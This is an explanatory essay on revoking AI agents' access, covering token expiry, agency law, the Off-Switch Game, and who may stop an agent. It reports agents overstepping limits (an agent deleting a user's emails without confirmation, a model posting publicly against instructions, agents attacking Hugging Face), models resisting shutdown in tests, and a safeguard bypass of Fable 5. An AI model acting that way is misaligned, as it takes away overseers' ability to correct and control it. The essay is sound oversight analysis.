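Suppose the household agent starts making harmful bookings at two a minute. A monitor takes ten minutes to notice, an employee takes five minutes to decide, and the agent's token has up to an hour left. It can make up to 2 × 75 = 150 bookings. Other arrangements do better:

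| Arrangement | Minutes to detect | Minutes to decide | Minutes to take effect | Most actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 10 | 5 | 60 | 150 |
| Five-minute token | 10 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Five-minute token, faster monitor | 1 | 5 | 5 | 22 |
| Gateway check at every request, faster monitor | 1 | 5 | 0 | 12 |

These are worst cases, because a token may be about to expire when the employee decides to withdraw access. If the time left on a one-hour token is equally likely to be anything up to 60 minutes, the average exposure is 90 bookings.

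It is best to shorten the longest delay first. Shortening the token saves 110 bookings, while the faster monitor saves only 18, whichever the company does first. But a short token limits exposure only once somebody has decided not to renew it, so its lifetime hardly matters if nobody notices the agent for days. OpenAI took nine days to identify its agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face, so five-minute tokens that renewed automatically would have made almost no difference.

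Short-lived tokens also have drawbacks. An agent that runs continuously needs 288 five-minute tokens a day, compared with 24 one-hour tokens. If the issuer goes down for ten minutes, every agent with a five-minute token stops, while most of those with one-hour tokens keep working.

Once the company has a gateway and a fast monitor, most of the remaining delay is the five minutes an employee takes to decide. Letting the monitor cut agents off by itself would remove that delay, but almost all alarms are false when harmful actions are rare, so it would mostly cut off agents that had done nothing wrong. As a better compromise, the monitor could suspend the agent's payments automatically, and an employee could decide within a few minutes whether to restore them. A false alarm would then delay the family only briefly.

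The calculation also assumes a steady rate, but an agent stuck in a loop might take 200 actions a minute. With the five-minute token and the faster monitor, that would come to 2,200 actions. A limit on actions per token helps. If the limit is 20, the agent can take at most 20 more actions after the issuer stops renewing, however fast it works. But the agent can keep getting new tokens until somebody notices, so the issuer also has to limit how often the agent can renew.

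### Web certificates

Websites had a revocation system long before AI agents existed, and for years it worked badly. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a signed statement that ties the bank's name to a cryptographic key. A thief who steals the matching secret key may be able to impersonate the bank until the certificate expires, possibly years later. The bank can ask the issuer to revoke the certificate, but this protects customers only if their browsers have up-to-date revocation information.

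Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, studied about five million certificates from 74 scans of the internet. More than 8% of the unexpired certificates had been revoked, mostly because of Heartbleed, a software flaw that could expose websites' secret keys. The researchers also ran 244 tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system to see whether browsers checked for revocation. Desktop browsers checked only some of the time, and no mobile browser checked at all. Chrome relied partly on a list from Google that contained 0.35% of all revocations.

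Browser makers had reasons not to check whether certificates had been revoked. The median certificate's revocation list was 51 kilobytes, and one list was 76 megabytes, which was a lot to download on a phone before opening a web page. Asking the issuer about a single certificate was quicker, but it still added a delay and showed the issuer which websites people were visiting. Website owners also saw little point in revoking certificates if browsers didn't check, and the lack of revocations gave browser makers little reason to start checking.

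Most browsers also accepted a certificate when they couldn't check whether it had been revoked. Engineers call this soft-failing. It keeps websites working when an issuer's server is down, but it also lets an attacker who can block the check use a revoked certificate. The researchers preferred that browsers refuse the connection. An airline that deals with AI agents has the same choice when it can't reach the issuer of an agent's token. It could reasonably let the agent keep searching for fares but refuse to take payment until the check works.

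These measurements are more than a decade old, and browsers have improved. Firefox, for example, now downloads a compressed list that covers nearly all revocations. The industry is also reducing its reliance on revocation by shortening the life of certificates. In 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, in which browser makers and certificate issuers agree on rules, voted to cut the maximum life in stages from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit issuer, offers certificates that last about six days. If a thief steals a key just after the owner gets a certificate, cutting the limit from 398 days to 47 reduces the time he can use it by 88%, even if no browser checks for revocations.

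Agents' tokens can have short lifetimes because software renews them automatically. But six days is far too long for an agent with a credit card, which could take more than 17,000 actions in that time at two a minute. Expiry is a good backup in case a cancellation gets lost, but payments still need a check at each request.

### What revocation cannot undo

Revoking an agent's access can only prevent future actions. Garrett Gross, whose company sells access controls, argues in a commentary for SC Media that a kill switch comes late because the agent has already acted by the time somebody uses it. This is true of a leaked message, but if an agent is making phantom bookings at a hotel, stopping it partway can still prevent the rest.

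Withdrawing an agent's access may not stop an action it has already scheduled. Suppose the household agent has reserved a rental car and queued an instruction with the rental company to pay at midnight. At 11 pm, the assistant company cancels the task, ends the process and revokes the token. The payment can still go through, because the rental company had already accepted the instruction and may not check the token again. Zhu and Wang use a similar example to argue that none of these three steps proves that an agent's authority has run out. In their small test suite, a scheduled action went through in the two runs with cancellation alone and in one run that ended the authority without telling the destination. It failed in the two runs where the destination also refused anything that depended on the old authority.

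Stopping an agent can cause harm. If the household agent has cancelled the family's old flights but hasn't yet bought the new ones, cutting it off leaves four people without seats. Help Net Security gives the example of an agent that keeps a customer record up to date. After somebody deletes the agent, another system keeps sending quotes based on the old record. Before shutting down an agent for good, a company should find the agent's unfinished work and decide who will complete it. In an emergency, it may be better to remove only the agent's power to pay, so that it can still tell people the status of its work.

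Since revocation can't repair the past, a company can arrange matters so that less of the past is final. One way is to delay actions. If the company holds each booking for *d* minutes before sending it, and the agent loses its access *T* minutes after going wrong, the number of harmful bookings that reach the hotel is

*r* × (*T* − *d*)

or zero if *d* is longer than *T*. With the five-minute token and the faster monitor, *T* is 11 minutes. A ten-minute hold then reduces the exposure from 22 bookings to two. This works only if the company checks the agent's authority again when it releases each booking. Otherwise the other 20 will leave the queue on schedule.

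Spending limits work even if nobody notices a problem. Twenty-two purchases of $100 would cost the family $2,200, but a card with a $500 limit would cap the loss there, however long the company takes to respond. The limit has to apply to total spending, because an agent can get around a per-purchase limit by making many small purchases.

Reversible transactions help when an error turns up later. Card companies can reserve money without transferring it, so a hotel could hold $200 on the family's card and collect it only on arrival. But if the family can cancel for free until the day before, the hotel risks being unable to resell the room. A short cancellation period, perhaps an hour after booking, is fairer because it gives the family time to catch the agent's mistake and still leaves the hotel weeks to find another guest.

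None of these methods can recover a secret, so it is better to keep private information away from the agent in the first place. An agent that books flights needs the term dates but not the family's messages.

### When the other side hasn't heard

Even if every technical measure works, the family may be liable for what the agent does afterwards. Under section 3.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, ending an agent's actual authority doesn't automatically end its apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has permission to act.

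In the English case *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a husband had presented his wife to a trader as someone who could buy on his behalf. He then became insane, which ended her authority, but the trader didn't know and kept supplying her. When the husband recovered, he had to pay. The rule is defensible, though it seems harsh, because the husband had led the trader to believe his wife had authority and the trader had no way of knowing it had ended.

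Suppose a hotel has taken six bookings from the household agent, and the family paid for them all. On Monday, the family tells the assistant company that the agent may no longer book anything. On Tuesday, the agent makes a seventh booking because the revocation didn't get through. The hotel has good reason to think the agent is still authorized. American courts might apply the rule only by analogy, since the *Restatement* treats software as an instrument of the person using it, but the family may still have to pay. The family would be much safer if it had told the hotel on Monday.

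Telling everyone is hard when an agent deals with hundreds of businesses. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose to make the legal and technical cancellations a single event. In their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a public registry ties each agent to a person or company that answers for it. The agent's authority comes from contracts that software can read, and each participating organisation runs a checkpoint that compares every proposed action with those contracts. A cancellation would go as follows:

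1. Something happens that the contract lists as a reason to end the agent's authority, such as an instruction from the principal or a breach of the contract.
2. After any notice period in the contract, the system ends the authority and tells the agent's own checkpoint to refuse further actions.
3. Every credential that derives from the agent's becomes invalid, including those of its sub-agents.
4. The checkpoints of other organisations receive the cancellation and refuse the agent too.
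5. A log records when the legal authority ended and when the agent actually stopped.

A hotel that has lost contact with the system stops accepting the agent when the agent's credential expires, so the expiry time limits how long the gap can last. Blycha and colleagues suggest that the contract should also specify who bears any loss during the gap. If the contract requires the hotel to check the agent's authority and the hotel ignores a failed check, the hotel will struggle to argue that it reasonably believed the agent had permission.

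The two times in the log are probably the most useful part. If the authority ended at 2:00 pm and the hotel's checkpoint received notice at 2:03, a court can see which bookings were made in those three minutes. But the contract could treat the hotel as notified as soon as the system records a cancellation, even if the message hasn't arrived. That would shift the risk of a slow network from the family to the hotel, and a small hotel may have little say in the terms.

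AULA is still a proposal, and its designers list testing it as future work. It would also need many organisations to join. Blycha and colleagues accept that legislation determines whether a registry entry counts as notice to an outsider. For now, a family that has cancelled an agent should email the businesses the agent dealt with most often to tell them.

### Whether an agent would let people switch it off

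Operators can't rely on an agent to cooperate with its own shutdown. In some tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. An agent can have a reason to do this even if it doesn't fear death. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and an agent whose goal is to book a trip can't book it once it has been switched off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what kind of agent would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot considering an act can switch itself off, propose the act and let the human decide, or act without giving the human a chance to stop it. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure what that is.

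Suppose the act is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the robot simply acts, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switching itself off is worth 0. If it defers to a human who always makes the right choice, the human allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore does best by leaving the switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, if the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could turn out either good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot information it can't get any other way.

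The result depends on several assumptions:

- The robot's goal is to benefit the human.
- The robot is uncertain about what would benefit the human.
- The human knows whether the act is good and chooses accordingly.
- Asking costs nothing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also relax the assumption that the human always chooses correctly. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. In the numerical example, suppose the human makes the right choice with probability *k*, whether the act is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 6*k* − 8(1 − *k*), or 14*k* − 8, which is positive only if *k* is above about 57%. If the human approves everything by reflex, deferring is worth −2, the same as acting without asking.

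The robot's confidence also affects whether it gains by deferring. If it thinks the act is good with probability 0.95, acting has an expected value of 8.5, and deferring is better only if the human is right more than about 90% of the time. So an agent that overestimates its own judgement has a reason to bypass people who would have corrected it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

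Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the AI system knows. In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files and has either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. Only the human knows which. The AI system has some code for the job, written for either the old version or the new one, and only the AI system knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

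| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Human has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Human has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI system always asks, the human can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse if she has version 1.0 and agree if she has version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. They can raise that to 1.75 if the AI system runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, where a mistake could crash the computer. So an AI system can have a reason to avoid the off switch even when it has exactly the same goals as the human and the human is perfectly rational.

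Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human somewhat more information can make the AI system defer less often. But if the AI system can tell her which code it has, she has full information and can make every decision herself, which raises the average payoff to 2. This is another reason for approval screens to show the details clearly.

Making the AI system ask every time may also make sense, even when it can't explain everything. The higher payoff of 1.75 depends on the system sharing the human's goals. Someone unsure of that might sensibly accept a payoff of 1 to be able to stop the system.

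Today's agents aren't built to fit this model. Developers can and should train agents to accept correction, but the family can't easily check whether the training worked. It is safer to withdraw access through a system the agent doesn't control. For example, a card company can decline a payment without the agent's cooperation and without knowing what the agent was trying to achieve.

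## Who may withdraw access

A card company can decline an agent's payments without the agent's cooperation, but someone must have the right to request this. The user, the developer, the websites where the agent acts and the state all have some claim to that right. Since November 2025, each of the four has stopped an AI system or tried to, and each attempt exposed a different weakness.

### The user

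The user's claim is the easiest to accept. In agency law, a principal can generally end a human agent's authority at any time, even if that breaks a contract, and it would be odd to give software more protection. But withdrawing access can be difficult in practice. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that her agent had begun deleting her emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

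Yue had every right to stop the agent and knew far more about AI than most users, but she had no way to stop it within reach. A household agent should have a stop button that works from any family member's phone and doesn't go through the agent. It makes sense to let any adult in the family press it, but only the account holder restart the agent.

TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* reports that some companies already want powers like a kill switch from their AI suppliers. But users can't be the only ones able to stop an agent, because they may be asleep or may like what it is doing. For example, a family may be happy for its agent to hold ten hotel rooms until everyone has chosen one, even though other people can't book those rooms in the meantime.

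### The developer

A developer can stop a model for all its users at once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company did this to a model that only its own staff were using. The model, which can work by itself for very long periods, did things that OpenAI's tests had not predicted. In one case, it published results on a public website after OpenAI had told it to post them only on Slack. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people working on the same problem had already seen the method and used it.

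OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, since each step can seem harmless alone. When the monitor detects a possible attempt to bypass a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access.

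This is a sensible way to run a pause, because OpenAI restored access only after it had changed something and tested the change. But OpenAI chose the tests, graded the results and decided when to resume. It published no detection rates, and replaying old failures is weak evidence about new ones. The pause was also cheap, since no paying customer lost anything. A developer that has to switch off a popular product loses revenue every day, and some of its customers won't come back.

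The pause didn't protect against failures elsewhere in the company. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the same day it identified its agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face.

Letting the user dismiss the monitor's alarms works well if the agent may be ignoring the user's own instructions, but not if the user benefits from what the agent is doing. If a family's agent is filling a hotel's calendar, for example, the family gains from the bookings and shouldn't decide whether they can continue. The company that provides the assistant should decide, although it has some interest in pleasing its customer.

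### The website

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about an agent that acts with its users' permission but against the website owner's wishes. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop from inside a customer's Amazon account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it wouldn't authorise Perplexity's AI products to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

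On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The order banned Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and told it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Chesney thought users' permission probably didn't count without Amazon's. But the order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put it on hold on 17 March, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

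On 4 August, a panel of the Ninth Circuit threw the order out. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision turned on how the assistant works:

1. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity.
2. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating Amazon's website.
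3. The user's computer carries them out, so Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's.

The panel concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Since the CFAA applies to whoever accesses a computer without authorisation, Amazon was unlikely to win against Perplexity. The panel distinguished an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company's own systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook. It also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

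McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, reports that the panel worried about exposing ordinary users of agents to criminal liability. But if the user is the one accessing Amazon, as the panel reasoned, the obvious person for Amazon to pursue is the user. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. A footnote in the opinion says Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon could perhaps close a customer's account, which might hurt a family more than losing the agent.

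The ruling is also narrow. The panel left open other legal claims and suggested that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose developer's servers contact Amazon directly. An assistant that shops overnight while the user's laptop is closed would probably have to run on the developer's servers. Amazon would have the same reasons to object wherever the program runs, so it seems odd for the result to depend on its location.

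On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the ruling. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Amazon's complaint that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" enter their systems. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on two of its claims, so the lawsuit can continue.

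Amazon says it wants to protect its customers' accounts. Perplexity says the real reason is that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on the site, as The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports. Amazon could have both motives. It also has its own shopping assistant, which gives it a competitive reason to keep Perplexity's out.

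A hotel has a better case for excluding an agent that fills the hotel's calendar with fake bookings than Amazon has for excluding one that buys things without looking at the advertisements. A fair rule would let websites exclude agents that cause damage, require agents to identify themselves so that websites can do this, and hold a website's own agent to the same standard. Amazon would like the first two parts of this rule, and Perplexity would like the third.

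### The state

Governments can order developers to stop a model, and the United States has already done something similar. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it received an order on 12 June to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order gave no details of the security concern behind it.

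Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everybody. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too, although the order didn't apply to them. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

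Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the two sides disagree about how dangerous this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says the method unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic says it enabled only routine defensive work, which several weaker models could also do. One of these was Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If Anthropic is right, the order took a tool away from law-abiding users and left similar abilities available to anyone who wanted to misuse them.

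Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Far fewer had probably used it in its first three days, but nearly all of them had presumably done nothing wrong, and they lost access without warning. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies had built such models into internal tools and autonomous agents. If the household agent had run on Fable 5, it might have stopped after cancelling the family's old flights and before buying new ones. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers who could switch quickly lost less.

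DeBardeleben observes that neither Anthropic nor the government treated good alignment test results as sufficient, and that both relied on controlling who could use the model. That seems right, but the control was too crude to apply the order narrowly. A company that can suspend one user, country or capability can obey a narrow order without shutting out everyone else, but it has to build those controls before the order arrives.

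The way the suspension ended also raises the concern that a government that can withdraw a product overnight, without published reasons, could use that power to obtain concessions that have little to do with safety. Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for government research. Most of these promises seem reasonable. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that the Commerce Secretary said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments if they follow a fair and transparent process set out in law.

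### Two American bills

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. It would cover an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power if the company operates the system, offers it to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

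The revenue test may exempt new models in their first year. If each model counts as a separate system, a new one can't meet the test because it earned nothing the year before. Fable 5 would then have been exempt when it came out. The department could fix this, since the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of these things had happened outside structured testing:

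- An AI system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It pursued a goal its developer or operator had not intended, which the bill calls loss of control.

The last trigger is so broad that, read literally, it could cover an agent that books a 4 a.m. flight because it pursues low prices at the expense of everything else. The bill also has an exception for testing. Anadolu Agency notes that the attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, might not have triggered it because the attack happened during an evaluation. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left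 theirs.

The order would have to be proportionate. Companies would need to be able to suspend a single account or pattern of use as well as the whole system. But the bill only tells the department to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. These measures would have helped Fable 5's users most, so it would be better to make them compulsory.

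A company that received an order would have to notify users where practicable, preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then check. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the Secretary would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout, so a company that waited the full 48 hours could be offline for a week before getting the department's answer. The company would also have 60 days from the order to go to a federal appeals court. Users would have no right to appeal.

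Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and breaking the bill's other rules up to $2 million. A product that earns $500 million a year brings in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine is a strong deterrent. Above $7.3 billion a year, daily revenue exceeds the maximum fine, and a company might be tempted to pay it and keep ignoring the order. The government could still ask a court to intervene.

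The bill probably wouldn't have authorised the order against Fable 5, because the bill's triggers don't clearly include people getting around a model's safeguards. The bill also doesn't limit export controls, so a future administration could use them again, as in June, and avoid the bill's deadlines and appeals. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed the bill as H.R. 9917 and still in committee in late August.

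Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch, but would let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected. According to A News, a Turkish broadcaster, Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy said that another study could cause further delay. The Senate could still take up the bill through its ordinary procedure.

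Paul is right that a broad mandate could reach software that needs no special controls, though a threshold like the one in the House bill would exclude most of it. Kennedy's approach avoids giving the government a power it could abuse. But OpenAI already had the power to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it took nine days to find out that they were responsible.

### European rules

The European Union's AI Act (2024) divides the power to stop an AI system among the people using it, its provider and public authorities. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing one can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. A company using a high-risk system must suspend it if the company has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. National authorities can order providers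 to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system.

High-risk systems include many used in hiring and credit scoring, but an agent that books holidays probably isn't one. National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, mainly AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

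Other rules cover general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before a decision, unless the matter is urgent. Anthropic got no such period in June. However, an agent that is breaking into servers could do a lot of damage in ten working days.

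### Too late or too early

None of the four holders bears all the costs of a decision. Let *H* be the harm to outsiders if a suspected fault is real and the service runs for another day, and *C* the cost to everyone of stopping it for a day. If *p* is the probability that the fault is real, stopping is worthwhile when *pH* > *C*. But a holder that counts only a share *a* of the harm and a share *b* of the cost stops when

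*p* > *bC* / (*aH*)

Suppose *H* is $1 million and *C* is $200,000, of which the users lose $150,000 and the developer $50,000. With some invented but plausible shares, the holders act at very different points:

| Who decides | Share of harm counted | Share of stopping cost counted | Stops when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everything | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Users | 0% | 75% | Never |
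| Developer | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Official who gets blamed for disasters | 100% | 10% | 2% |
| Website that the agent is harming | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The developer withdraws access too late, while the official and the website withdraw it too early. A website that competes with the agent is worse still, because it gains from stopping the agent even when nothing is wrong. If the developer paid for more of the harm, it would withdraw access at a lower chance of a fault. Its threshold would be right if it paid for 25% of the harm. If it paid for all of it, it would withdraw access too early, at a 5% chance of a fault, because it would still ignore what its users lose when the agent is stopped.

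Letting several parties stop an agent reduces the risk that nobody does, but it also leads to more mistaken stops. Suppose that each of four parties would stop the agent in 60% of real emergencies and 10% of false alarms, and that they decide independently. If any one of them can act alone, they stop it in 97% of real emergencies but also in 34% of false alarms. If two have to agree, the figures fall to 82% and 5%.

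A reasonable compromise is to let one holder pause an agent for an hour and require a second holder to extend the pause. Most mistaken pauses would then interrupt users for only an hour. But in about 15% of real emergencies, the agent would start again after that hour, so the assistant company might have to keep the agent's ability to make payments disabled for longer.

The person who confirms a pause in an agent's access shouldn't profit from the decision. In a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, neither company should have that role. Even an independent reviewer needs evidence, such as the bookings or messages that led to the complaint, because a hotel's competitor could invent a complaint to get the hotel's customers' agents suspended.

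American copyright law has dealt with a similar problem for more than 25 years. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website usually removes material when it receives a complaint. The person who posted it can send a counter-notice, and the website generally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents a claim can owe damages, though courts seldom impose them. The same structure could work for agents if the deadlines were in hours, because someone trying to book a flight can't wait two weeks.

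Users should also be able to appeal, since their interests can differ from the developer's. A developer may prefer to settle with a regulator whose goodwill it will need later, even if its users have a strong case. Advance notice is harder to provide, because an operator who learns that a suspension is coming can speed up the agent's work or move the agent elsewhere. Whoever orders an urgent suspension could instead tell users within a few hours what has stopped, why, for how long, and how to object.

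Fallback systems make stopping an agent less disruptive, which makes it easier to stop one in time. The assistant company could keep a second model ready and test it every month on ordinary bookings. Without testing, the backup may behave differently from the first model and make new mistakes while staff are still dealing with the old ones. The company also has to make sure the backup doesn't continue the task that caused the suspension.

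### Models that nobody can recall

Many of these powers depend on a company controlling the model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The developer can stop offering the download but can't switch off copies that others already have. The European Commission's power to request a recall has the same limit in practice.

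The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't seem to cover a developer that only publishes a model for download, since that developer doesn't operate the model for others. But the bill does tell the department to consider how companies make weights available when it updates its definitions. According to Ted Lieu's office (2026), Lieu has argued that the bill should pass this year because advanced closed-weight models are already hacking other companies.

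With an open model, the power to stop an agent passes to those who control the services it needs, such as hosting companies, card companies and websites. Some of them have commercial reasons to abuse this power, and the developer can no longer provide a less drastic alternative. But open models also protect users from sudden withdrawal. A business running its own copy on 12 June would not have been affected.

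### What a third party can do today

A hotel can limit how somebody else's agent uses its services. It can refuse further bookings from the account, require a deposit, and change its terms of service to restrict agents. These measures work only if the hotel can recognise the agent when it comes back, which Amazon couldn't easily do with Comet.

To stop the agent everywhere, the hotel needs help from someone with more control over it. The hotel should send its booking records to the company that provides the assistant and ask it to suspend the agent's power to make reservations. That request is easier to grant than one to close the customer's account. If the company doesn't reply, the hotel can try the service that hosts the agent. In Europe, anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the AI Act can complain to a national authority, although phantom bookings may not break it.

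The hotel can also ask a court for an injunction. It would have to show that it is likely to win and, usually, that money couldn't make up for the harm. Money can easily make up for lost room revenue, so a claim for compensation is more promising. A company whose private data an agent keeps copying would have a better chance of getting an injunction.

Victims of a break-in have more options. According to The Indian Express, the breached company, its employees, and customers whose data the agent exposed could all sue, most likely for negligence. They could sue the agent's developer, its deployer, or in some cases the company that failed to keep the agent out. It is less certain whether anti-hacking law applies, because it requires intent and no court has decided how to establish intent when software acts on its own. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue OpenAI.

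A company that finds an agent in its systems shouldn't wait for any of this. Once it has changed its passwords and saved its logs, it should contact whoever can switch the agent off.

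## Checking that the conditions hold

Contacting the company behind an agent helps only if somebody there can find the agent's record and stop the agent. A company may sincerely promise this even though nobody has ever tried it. Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done*, borrows NIST's standard that something is trustworthy when there is enough evidence to support the claim that it is. She lists ten "trust pillars", including accountability, redress and limits on delegation, and hopes that people will find ways to measure them. Engineers can test accountability, monitoring and revocation fairly directly.

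### Three tests

To test accountability, an engineer can take a sample of the agent's actions and try to reach the person who answers for each one. The sample should come from the records of hotels and airlines, because a sample of the assistant company's log would miss any action that wasn't logged. For each booking, someone without inside knowledge has to find out which agent made it, for which household and with what permission. They then need a reply from a named employee who can explain the booking, not an automatic message from the support desk.

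Suppose the tester traces 30 bookings out of 30. If a share *u* of all bookings were untraceable, the chance of this happening would be

(1 − *u*)³⁰

If *u* is 10%, that is about 4%, so the tester can be fairly confident that less than a tenth of bookings are untraceable. To be similarly confident that the share is below 1%, the tester would need about 300 successful traces.

The employee's explanation also has to be right. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) proposes that the record of every important choice should include the condition under which the agent would have chosen differently. Someone else uses the record to predict what the agent will do if something changes, and a tester then makes that change. For example, if the record gives price as the reason for booking the 9 am flight, the tester can make the 7 am flight cheaper and run the task several times. If the agent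 still books the 9 am flight, the record left out something important. Lumbroso doesn't claim that this test reveals what the model computed. His examples come mainly from his own projects, which he accepts are not controlled evidence.

The engineer tests monitoring by planting a known fault and timing the response. The company could set up a dummy hotel, have a test household's agent hold eleven rooms there or work from last year's term dates, and record when an alarm goes off and when somebody acts on it. The staff on duty shouldn't know about the test, and some tests should happen at 3 am on a Sunday. The engineer also has to count false alarms, since a monitor that flagged everything would catch every planted fault.

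If staff catch 18 of 20 planted faults within ten minutes, the best estimate of the detection rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 68% and 99%. Which faults they missed may be more informative than the percentage. If both misses were wrong dates and all 18 catches were excess bookings, the company may have no working monitor for dates.

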